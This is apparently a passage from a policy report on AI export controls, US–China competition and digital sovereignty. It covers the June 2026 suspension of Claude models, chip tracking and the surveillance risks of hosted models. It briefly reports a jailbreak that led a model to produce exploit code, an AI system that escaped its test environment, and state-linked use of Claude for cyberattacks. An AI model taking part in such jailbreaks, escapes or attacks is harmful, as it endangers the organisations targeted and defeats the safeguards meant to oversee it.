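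Each of these advantages to the seller is a reason for the buyer to hesitate. In Copeland's formula, stickiness makes a cut-off more harmful, so a buyer needs more confidence that the service will continue. IFP writes that most countries want American technology "but not American dependency", and that many may see an attempt to arrange a long-term partnership as coercive. The United States wants to sign up customers quickly, before China can offer them a comparable system, but countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reason to wait and deal with both.

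To reassure such buyers, IFP suggests building data centres in their countries and using confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. It also suggests giving governments tools to test American models themselves. Confidential computing would reduce the risk of spying, and a local data centre would be subject to local law. But an American company could still be running the service, and Washington could order it to stop. A buyer that owned its chips and ran a downloaded model would be much safer from a cut-off, but Washington would lose most of what attracts it to cloud services.

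### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

The State Department started a parallel diplomatic effort, called Pax Silica, in late 2025. Its members say in a non-binding declaration that they will cooperate on the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI models, and they get access to shared investment projects. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Japan, India, Kazakhstan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the European Union among the members in June 2026.

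On 25 June, 35 countries also signed an AI Opportunity Statement in Washington. Bahrain signed without being a member of Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. In it, the signatories support light regulation and private investment, and say they intend to expand access to compute and to explore exporting "our AI stack" together. They do not promise quantities or prices, or guarantee that access will continue. The statement does not mention China or forbid signatories from joining other groups.

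Less than two months later, the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories that would add such a condition. Reuters saw the undated draft but could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether it would change first. According to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with China* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, the department wrote in the draft that governments should "choose deliberately". It wrote that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and that those that joined China's rival organisation would lose their place in the American coalition. An unnamed US official said the point was that countries "can't have it both ways".

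Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both sides. Its large reserves of critical minerals give it bargaining power. The United States had celebrated it in June as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica.

The letter may never have been sent in that form, but it still matters to anyone weighing an American offer. The governments had signed a vague statement of shared aims, and the letter would have attached an entry condition they had not agreed to. Hirschman described this kind of influence over trading partners. An American official could fairly answer that the United States has no duty to share investments or sensitive technology with a country that also works closely with its main rival.

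### China's replies

Asked about the letter on 19 August, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that all countries have the right to choose their partners according to their own conditions and needs (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*, 2026). He added that China opposes forcing them to take sides and wants everyone to respect "digital sovereignty", a state's control over its own data and technology. The ministry also defended the right of countries to choose their own AI technologies in a separate position paper on cyberspace. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, was harsher and called the American effort a futile gamble.

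In a friendlier appeal, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, told Newsweek after Xi's September visit that the United States should not draw an "iron curtain" around AI and should treat it as an area for cooperation. He described the competition as a race to catch up with one another rather than a wrestling match with a loser, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He also recommended openness, noting that an American company had used a Chinese open-weight model in July to stop an attack by an AI system that had escaped its test environment.

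Chinese academics have looked more closely at the mechanics. In March 2026 a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of the Exports Program together with a draft American chip rule that had leaked and that officials had just withdrawn. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that the draft would have treated orders according to size:

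- below 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, buyers might get an exemption but would still have to pass detailed checks
- above 1,000, they would probably need approval from the US government before applying for a licence
- above 200,000, their government would have to give security guarantees, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI

The Fudan analysis argues that American officials might also claim the right to inspect servers and read operating logs in other countries. A data centre in Europe would then be like an "enclave" under American management. It describes the Exports Program as a gentler way to seek similar control, since Washington can influence the world's data centres through a small group of approved suppliers without reviewing every project.

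It applies the same suspicion to chip sales to China. It argues that a complete ban could speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, so Washington may see more advantage in limiting the number and power of the chips it sells and keeping China a follower. This reading has some basis, since Lutnick had described much the same plan on television.

The "enclave" charge is weaker because it rests on a draft that never took effect and partly on predictions of how officials would have used it. But the worry is shared outside China. The analysis quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at IFP, who feared that the draft's worldwide scope showed an intention to use chips as leverage over allies. Some of the draft's terms have since appeared in actual deals.

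### How Qatar, India and Brazil have responded

Qatar accepted American terms in November 2026. Under the agreement described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. QAI's allocation alone is double the cap Qatar would have faced under the Diffusion Rule, before counting any improvement in the chips since then.

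The deal limits who can enter the data centres or use them remotely, and it requires operators to verify their customers. American officials will monitor compliance continuously. If relations worsened, Washington could stop approving deliveries and perhaps order the American operators to refuse Qatari customers. Disabling the chips that QAI had already installed would be harder.

Qatar had agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes investment in the United States. The Fudan analysis reports that the UAE similarly promised to invest about $1.4 trillion over ten years and accepted security terms that included removing Huawei equipment. The United States then approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia. A small, rich state that already relies on American forces for its defence adds relatively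 little to its dependence by buying American AI, and its investments give it some leverage over Washington.

India has taken the American offer while paying for an alternative, as it did with GPS and NavIC. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the US delegation promoted what it called "sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). India joined Pax Silica, and its technology minister attended the June meeting in Washington. But since 2024 India has had its own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). By late 2025 the mission was offering Indian researchers and start-ups the use of some 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. It is also paying Indian companies to train models.

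Most of those chips are American designs, so India would still suffer if new supplies stopped. But it would keep the chips it already had and engineers who know how to train a model. India is reducing its vulnerability in the layers it can afford to build, while accepting dependence on American chips.

Brazil's 2024 national AI plan provides about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over four years, including funding for a powerful public supercomputer and models suited to Brazilian needs. IFP wanted the Exports Program to prioritise Brazil and Indonesia. But the November rule requires licences for chips going to either country, because the bureau sees a higher risk there of chips reaching unauthorised users.

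An American cloud company can put advanced chips in a data centre in São Paulo without a licence if it reports what it ships, but a Brazilian company has to apply for a licence to put the same chips in a data centre next door. American operators may well be easier to police, but exempting them also makes it easier for Brazil to rent computing power than to own it. This gives Brazilian officials who already wanted more control over their AI before November a better argument for it.

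### Is digital sovereignty a trap?

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty a trap. There is a good case for that view, much of it about scale. Brazil's four-year plan costs less than one per cent of what the biggest American cloud companies expected to spend on AI in 2026. A government that insists on national models may leave its hospitals and companies with worse tools than their foreign competitors use, and still need imported chips to run them. If AI keeps improving quickly, waiting for a home-built system could do more harm than any plausible interruption of a foreign one. Governments can also use "sovereignty" as an excuse to protect favoured companies or keep a closer watch on their citizens' data.

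This argument is strong against trying to build everything at home but much weaker against keeping a fallback. In Keohane and Nye's terms, a country needs only a tolerable alternative, not an equally good one, and a modest national data centre running an open-weight model might be enough for its tax office and emergency services. That would protect a middling power at low cost. The order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 made the risk of losing access more credible, and Europe has since asked for guarantees of access.

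American officials support a form of AI sovereignty. The White House reported that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke in New Delhi of rejecting global governance in pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". In this sense, a country can be sovereign if it adopts excellent technology and makes its own rules for using it, even if the technology is American. The critics use a stricter definition, under which a government should be able to keep its services running when the supplier's government objects. An American package could meet both definitions if the buyer owned the hardware and held the model weights, but the packages IFP wants Washington to favour do not meet those conditions.

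### Would China's offers create the same dependence?

China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The organisation has 29 member countries and is based in Shanghai, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). Xi attended the launch and promoted Chinese open-weight models. When China first proposed the organisation in 2025, it said that members would work together on AI development and common rules, and that poorer countries would get help building their own skills. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) presents China's role as supplying something that everyone can use. These broad aims do not include the terms of supply that a government would need to plan a data centre.

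In practice, China's most useful offering is its open-weight models. Since nobody can recall a downloaded copy, they create less dependence than a hosted American service. But a country still needs new versions, and AsiaOne reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models. Human Rights in China points out that Chinese models also carry China's political restrictions abroad. A skilled user can retrain a downloaded model to remove some of these restrictions, but a ministry that installs the model for routine work may not notice them.

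Hardware would make customers more dependent. A country that built its data centres around Huawei's chips and software would face the same switching costs as one that built around Nvidia's, and it would rely on the Chinese government, which has already used mineral exports as leverage. For now the danger is limited because Huawei cannot meet demand in China.

China has been less exclusive about membership than the United States. It admitted Kazakhstan a month after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, which is consistent with the Chinese foreign ministry's talk of free choice. But China gives up little by being tolerant while it is the challenger trying to win customers from the leader. If China led in AI, it might also ask its partners to choose.

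A country that doesn't want to depend fully on either China or the United States could run Chinese open-weight models on American chips that it owns. If Beijing withheld new models or Washington withheld new chips, the country could keep using the ones it had. IFP warns against selling hardware by itself because that gives Chinese companies a chance to supply the software. The official American packages rule out this combination, but buyers who can get the chips can still assemble it themselves.

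## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Claude

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. By late on 12 June, no customer in any country could use either model.

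### From release to restoration

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a government official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and then became alarmed when another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

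At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, because a website can usually guess which country a user is in but not the user's citizenship. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and kept its older models running.

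Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. When it tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration attack. One of these was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so the order cannot have kept those abilities from China. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor. But officials had to judge the flaw quickly and may have feared that the same trick would unlock something worse.

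On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models, as well as computing power to test them.

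At first, only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations, including power and water companies, in more than 15 countries so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems.

### How using a model can count as an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian colleague in the same room, the law can treat this as an export to India. Lawyers call it a "deemed export".

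The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Claude through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about such services, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to all foreigners.

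A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and it is doubtful that using a chatbot involves one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House's remote-access bill was still before Congress, which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked the power to control remote access.

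The department could reply that a foreign developer can train its own model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, and so extract the technology without seeing it. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code and convert it into the object code that computers run. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of slow, difficult extraction doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make Claude's answers one. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another way the rules could apply, which is that a single answer would count as technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the department restricted the models themselves and did not name any such items.

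The November rule on remote access avoids this problem because it requires licences for chips rather than for the use of a model.

These doubts did little for foreign users in June, because a court may take months to rule on the legality of an order that a government can issue in an afternoon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June, when the models had already been off for 11 days. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

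### What the allies asked for

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, began a summit in Evian, France, three days after the order. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, report that several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with American officials, mainly with Lutnick around the opening dinner. Selected countries or companies would get the best American models and could use them to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

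French president Emmanuel Macron led talks on the idea and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), German chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology should be available to all countries, but Europe also needed to catch up. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told technology executives that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The Europeans were asking Washington for access to the models more than for an end to its control over them.

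The summit ended without an agreement on access. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* called the scheme "an idea floated over dinner". Nine days later, the Commerce Department used the phrase "trusted partners" for its Mythos exemptions, but the organisations Anthropic said it could now supply were American.

The European Union tried again when it joined Pax Silica in late June. Roberto Viola, its most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that his first request was guaranteed access to American chips and AI models, and that he did not get even an informal promise of it. France had lifted its objections to joining only after informal assurances that members need not copy American chip controls, such as those on ASML's lithography machines.

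At the start of July the Commission was still seeking access to Mythos. A spokesperson told Axios that the Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A second supplier is useful if the first fails or raises its prices, but Anthropic and OpenAI both answer to the US government. In June, OpenAI had limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at Washington's request.

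Other governments also wanted a say in the controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set them rather than have them imposed from outside. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, thought governments had decided to work with the Americans where they could and "build around what we can't". By October the EU and Canada were planning a partnership to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI.

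The June order explains only part of this. The Commission proposed laws that month to favour European cloud and AI services, and one of its vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen, said that nobody should have a "kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. But the Commission had already published the proposals by the time of the summit, and a package of that size takes more than a few days to draft. *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) reports that for many European officials the turning point had come months earlier, when the White House tried to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. The order gave officials who already distrusted Washington an example involving AI.

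### A kill switch or a clumsy safety measure?

The German broadcaster DW concluded that access to AI can end overnight (Whiting (2026), in *AI showdown at G7*). Reiners thinks European fears of a kill switch are overblown. On this view, the administration panicked about a jailbreak and used export controls because it had no other tool. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering some of its most valuable companies to stop serving customers.

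Reiners is probably right about the motive. Washington does not appear to have demanded anything from a foreign government in return for lifting the order. An official said on the first day that the lockdown might last only weeks, and it did. The order also did little to China, where Anthropic did not offer Claude anyway. Apart from Americans, it mainly hurt customers in friendly countries.

But an innocent motive does not reassure a customer much. A country can try to avoid punishment by staying on good terms with Washington, but it can't stop a stranger from finding a jailbreak. Anthropic doubts that any company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find "universal" ones, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. If officials respond to those as they did in June, loyal allies will lose access again.

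The argument that a cut-off would hurt the United States also has limits. American customers lost Fable because the department defined the forbidden users by nationality. It could have named a country instead, since AI companies already refuse service by location. The companies would lose that country's business and some trust elsewhere, but Americans could keep using the model. Such an order would still be very expensive if it covered the whole EU, but would cost little if it covered only a small country or a single institution.

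*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes a narrow cut-off. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft first said that the court had made the decision, but later corrected this after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose the service altogether. In another case in the paper, the US Treasury only proposed to bar a Swiss bank, MBaer, from the American financial system. The bank, already fighting to keep its licence, dropped its appeal the next day and went into liquidation.

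The June order is weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Fable had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and those that had could go back to an older Claude model. In Keohane and Nye's terms, even their sensitivity was low. A hospital system that had spent two years building its work around a model would have suffered much more from the same 18-day cut-off.

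### What would a guarantee need to contain?

An American company cannot promise that its service will continue, because it must obey its government regardless of its contracts. Chavez therefore wants Washington to limit its own power over allies and trusted partners. The table compares his main terms with what happened in June.

| Proposed term | June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington may cut off a partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights | The letter cited military intelligence but accused no ally of anything |
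| The partner gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in narrowly defined emergencies | Anthropic had about 90 minutes, and its foreign customers had no warning |
| A restriction on a capability takes the narrowest workable form | Every foreign national lost access |
| Essential services, such as health care, keep running | The first exemptions, after two weeks, went to American organisations |
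| Congress eventually writes the limits into law | The department can still withdraw access when it sees fit |

Chavez thinks the last term matters most in the long run. Export control laws remain until Congress repeals them, while a president can cancel a predecessor's promise in a day. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office. A promise written into law would be harder to undo, though the McMahon Act of 1946 shows that Congress can break promises too.

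The emergency exception is the weakest part of the proposal. American officials apparently believed in June that they faced an emergency, so they might have issued much the same order under Chavez's rules. The rules would protect an ally only if someone outside the department could review an emergency order within days and lift it. A time limit would also help, because officials would have to justify each renewal.

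A customer could also ask for a backup that would keep working if the promise failed. Microsoft has committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Washington forced the company to suspend service. For AI, the backup would be a stored copy of a model that the customer could run itself. American officials would resist this for the most dangerous models, which they are also most likely to cut off.

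Washington has promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as the country keeps to agreed security terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" in the spring. The promise is only a policy, and it covers chips rather than hosted models. But Chavez argues that breaking such a public promise without good reason would damage Washington's reputation, which gives the promise some force.

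### What China could conclude

If the EU could not get a guarantee, China might reasonably expect to do worse. The EU has a huge market and ASML, most of its members are American military allies, and it had just agreed to join Washington's supply-chain group. The legal grounds for cutting off China would also be simpler, since one of the rules the Commerce Department stretched to cover Europeans was written with Chinese military intelligence in mind. Even Chavez's guarantee would exclude China, because he would offer it only to allies and trusted partners.

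China does have one advantage over the EU in that it has been more willing to retaliate. It regained access to the H20 in 2025 as part of a trade that included rare earths, while Europe signed up to Pax Silica without making access to AI a condition. Washington might therefore treat a bargain with a dangerous rival more carefully than a friend's request.

But a threat to withhold rare earths works best against a deliberate cut-off. If a jailbreak convinced American officials that a model could help someone attack the power grid, they would probably accept a few weeks' shortage of rare earths rather than leave the model running in China.

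## Crypto AG, the H20 and hosted models: access as a surveillance channel

A company that can cut off access to a hosted AI model can usually also read what its customers type into it, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. A rival government may fear spying more than a cut-off, because a customer would notice a cut-off at once but might not discover the spying for decades.

### The CIA's cipher company

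Crypto AG, a Swiss company founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, sold encryption machines. American and West German intelligence officers signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 to run it together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries. Its customers included Iran, Latin American military juntas, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, but the CIA kept the business going until 2018.

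A cipher machine of this kind combines each letter of a message with a character from a stream that looks random. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produces the same stream and removes it. An eavesdropper without the key has to try one setting after another. American codebreakers helped design the part that produced the stream, so that it seemed random but contained patterns they could exploit. If a machine had 10²⁰ possible settings, a computer testing a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If a hidden pattern ruled out all but one in ten billion of those settings, the same computer would need ten seconds.

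The company sold secure encryption machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. The buyers then sent their messages by radio or cable, where the US National Security Agency (NSA) could collect them. The Post, which had obtained a classified CIA history, reported that American officials used the intercepted messages to monitor Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis that began in 1979 and to pass Argentine military secrets to Britain during the Falklands War. At times in the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines.

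Suspicion did not always protect the customers. Argentina confronted Crypto AG after losing the Falklands War, accepted its reassurances and kept buying. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, points out that outsiders had long known about the rigging and that only the detailed documents were new.

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines, because they correctly suspected that the company had Western ties. Refusing probably did them little harm, since a large state can build its own cipher machines, but building an AI model as good as the leader's is much harder.

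### Snowden and China's purchases

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from American internet companies. Another document, published in 2014, described how NSA staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, planted surveillance devices in it and sent it on. A photograph showed staff opening a box from Cisco, an American manufacturer, whose chief executive complained to President Obama. Equipment can therefore arrive compromised even if its manufacturer denies spying in good faith.

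Cisco's orders from China fell by 18 per cent in the quarter after the first disclosures. Reuters found in 2015 that the Chinese central government's list of approved purchases had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. The number of approved foreign brands fell by a third over the same period, and nearly all the products added were Chinese.

Fear of spying explains only part of this. The disclosures, like Lutnick's remark years later, gave a strong argument to officials who already favoured Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies kept buying American chips in huge numbers. The effect was greatest where the state was buying equipment that carried its own communications.

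### The accusation against the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. It also said American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and American experts had said the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was "mature" (Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). The regulator did not name the experts or publish a test of an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

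The claim about American lawmakers was true. In May 2025 members of both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before they are exported. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who is a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that month that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The stated aim was to catch smugglers, but an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) covers chips exported to any foreign country, so it would also apply to chips that China buys legally.

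Companies could satisfy the bill with inspections, written declarations or "pings". For a ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no further away than

d = 200,000 × t / 2

where d is the distance in kilometres and t is the round trip in seconds. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second, it is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 thousandths. A smuggler can slow the reply down but can't speed it up. The method can establish roughly where a chip is, but not what it is calculating.

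Nvidia's trade association called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that pings need not allow government surveillance and would let the US approve more exports.

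On 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. A House committee approved it in March (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). In July, Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills, apparently the same ones (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass three such measures by the end of the year.

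Nvidia has already begun to track some chips. On 30 November it said that young cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a small program on the customer's servers reports the chips' health and identity, and Nvidia combines these reports with signal delays to estimate where the chips are. The estimate is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

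None of this shows that the H20 had a hidden function. The Chinese regulator treated what American politicians wanted from future chips as evidence about a chip already on sale. Spying through an AI chip would be harder than spying through a cipher machine. Crypto's customers broadcast their weakly encrypted messages themselves, whereas a rigged chip would have to send data out through the buyer's network, where engineers could look for it. A hidden timer that stopped the chip would be harder for a buyer to rule out, because it would need no signal.

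Beijing apparently considers the risk tolerable, since it has allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy thousands of Nvidia's more powerful H200s. But the Chip Security Act, if it passes, would make Beijing's accusation more plausible, because it would require some chips sold to China to be able to reveal their location.

### What the supplier of a hosted model can see

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the supplier, but the supplier normally has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Suppose a diplomat uses an American model to prepare for trade talks. The supplier already has the account holder's name, payment details and network address. The diplomat uploads the ministry's draft position and asks which concession would do the least damage. The supplier's computers handle the file, the question and the answer. If the diplomat has connected an email account so that the model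 can work as an agent, those computers also receive every message the model opens.

Over months, the logs also show which offices use the model, at what hours and on what subjects. A sudden run of questions about shipping insurance near a disputed island could reveal a plan before the ministry has sent any message about it. A factory's prompts might contain source code, defect rates or machine settings. The supplier of a hosted model also receives users' drafts and questions that show what they don't know, whereas Crypto AG's owners could read only the messages governments sent.

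AI companies have published evidence of how much they can see of what their users do. In a threat report of February 2025, OpenAI described a group of users who worked on a tool for monitoring social media with ChatGPT's help. The users said the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI also noted that the group wrote in Chinese and worked during business hours in mainland China. In October 2025 it reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, after their users had asked for help designing surveillance systems. A report of February 2026 described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to keep something like a diary of a covert campaign against critics abroad.

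OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so these people had bypassed its restrictions, but they did not hide what they were doing. The reports cover only users whom the company caught, many of whom gave themselves away. Even so, a Chinese ministry can conclude that an American company may identify the ministry's employees from their prompts and publish what they wrote.

### How long suppliers keep the logs, and who can demand them

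Storage rules vary by product and change often. OpenAI has normally deleted the records of customers who connect their own software to its models after 30 days, and it lets some businesses opt out of storage altogether. Terms that Anthropic published in 2025 allowed it to keep rule-breaking conversations for up to two years, and its safety software's scores for them for up to seven.

A court can override such rules. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The order lasted until late September and exempted customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

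American investigators can get a warrant for stored messages in a criminal case. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American law must hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. For intelligence, the most important law has been Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008 and has renewed several times. It has allowed the government to order American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. A special court approves the general rules, and the provider usually cannot tell the customer. The law covers companies that store or process data for the public, so it probably covers a company that hosts AI. A foreign ministry using such a company would be an obvious target.

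Crypto AG's spying is documented, but there is no public evidence that American intelligence agencies have read a foreign ministry's AI logs. The case for fearing hosted models therefore rests on what suppliers can see and what the law allows. The danger also depends on the customer. A restaurant chain has little to hide from the NSA, but a government would be reckless to let its diplomats or missile engineers use a rival's hosted model. Several US government agencies took the same precaution in early 2025 by banning the DeepSeek app from their devices, and Microsoft's president told the Senate that May that the company did not let its employees use it.

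### Why the supplier needs to look

Catching misuse is a good reason for suppliers to monitor their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude for cyberattacks on about 30 organisations around the world, and judged that the group was working for the Chinese state. The attackers broke into a few of the organisations, and Claude did most of the work. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed the accounts, warned the victims and shared its findings with the authorities.

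Without logs, the company would have found it much harder to detect the attack or identify the targets. A leader that offered China a powerful model without monitoring would have to accept more such attacks, some perhaps against itself. But the same logs would also reveal what Chinese diplomats used the model for, and China could not check that American officials used them only to investigate hackers.

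### Can a customer keep its work private?

A customer has several ways to hide its work from the supplier. Most of them also make misuse harder to detect.

| Remedy | What it hides from the supplier | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in the customer's country that the American supplier runs | Nothing | Prompts, files and account data |
| A data centre that a local company runs | Prompts and files, if the supplier has no remote access | The supplier's model, which the local company could copy |
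| Encrypted processing | Prompts and files | Account data, and the timing and amount of use |
| Running the weights at home | All use of the model | Any hidden flaw in the model or the imported chips |

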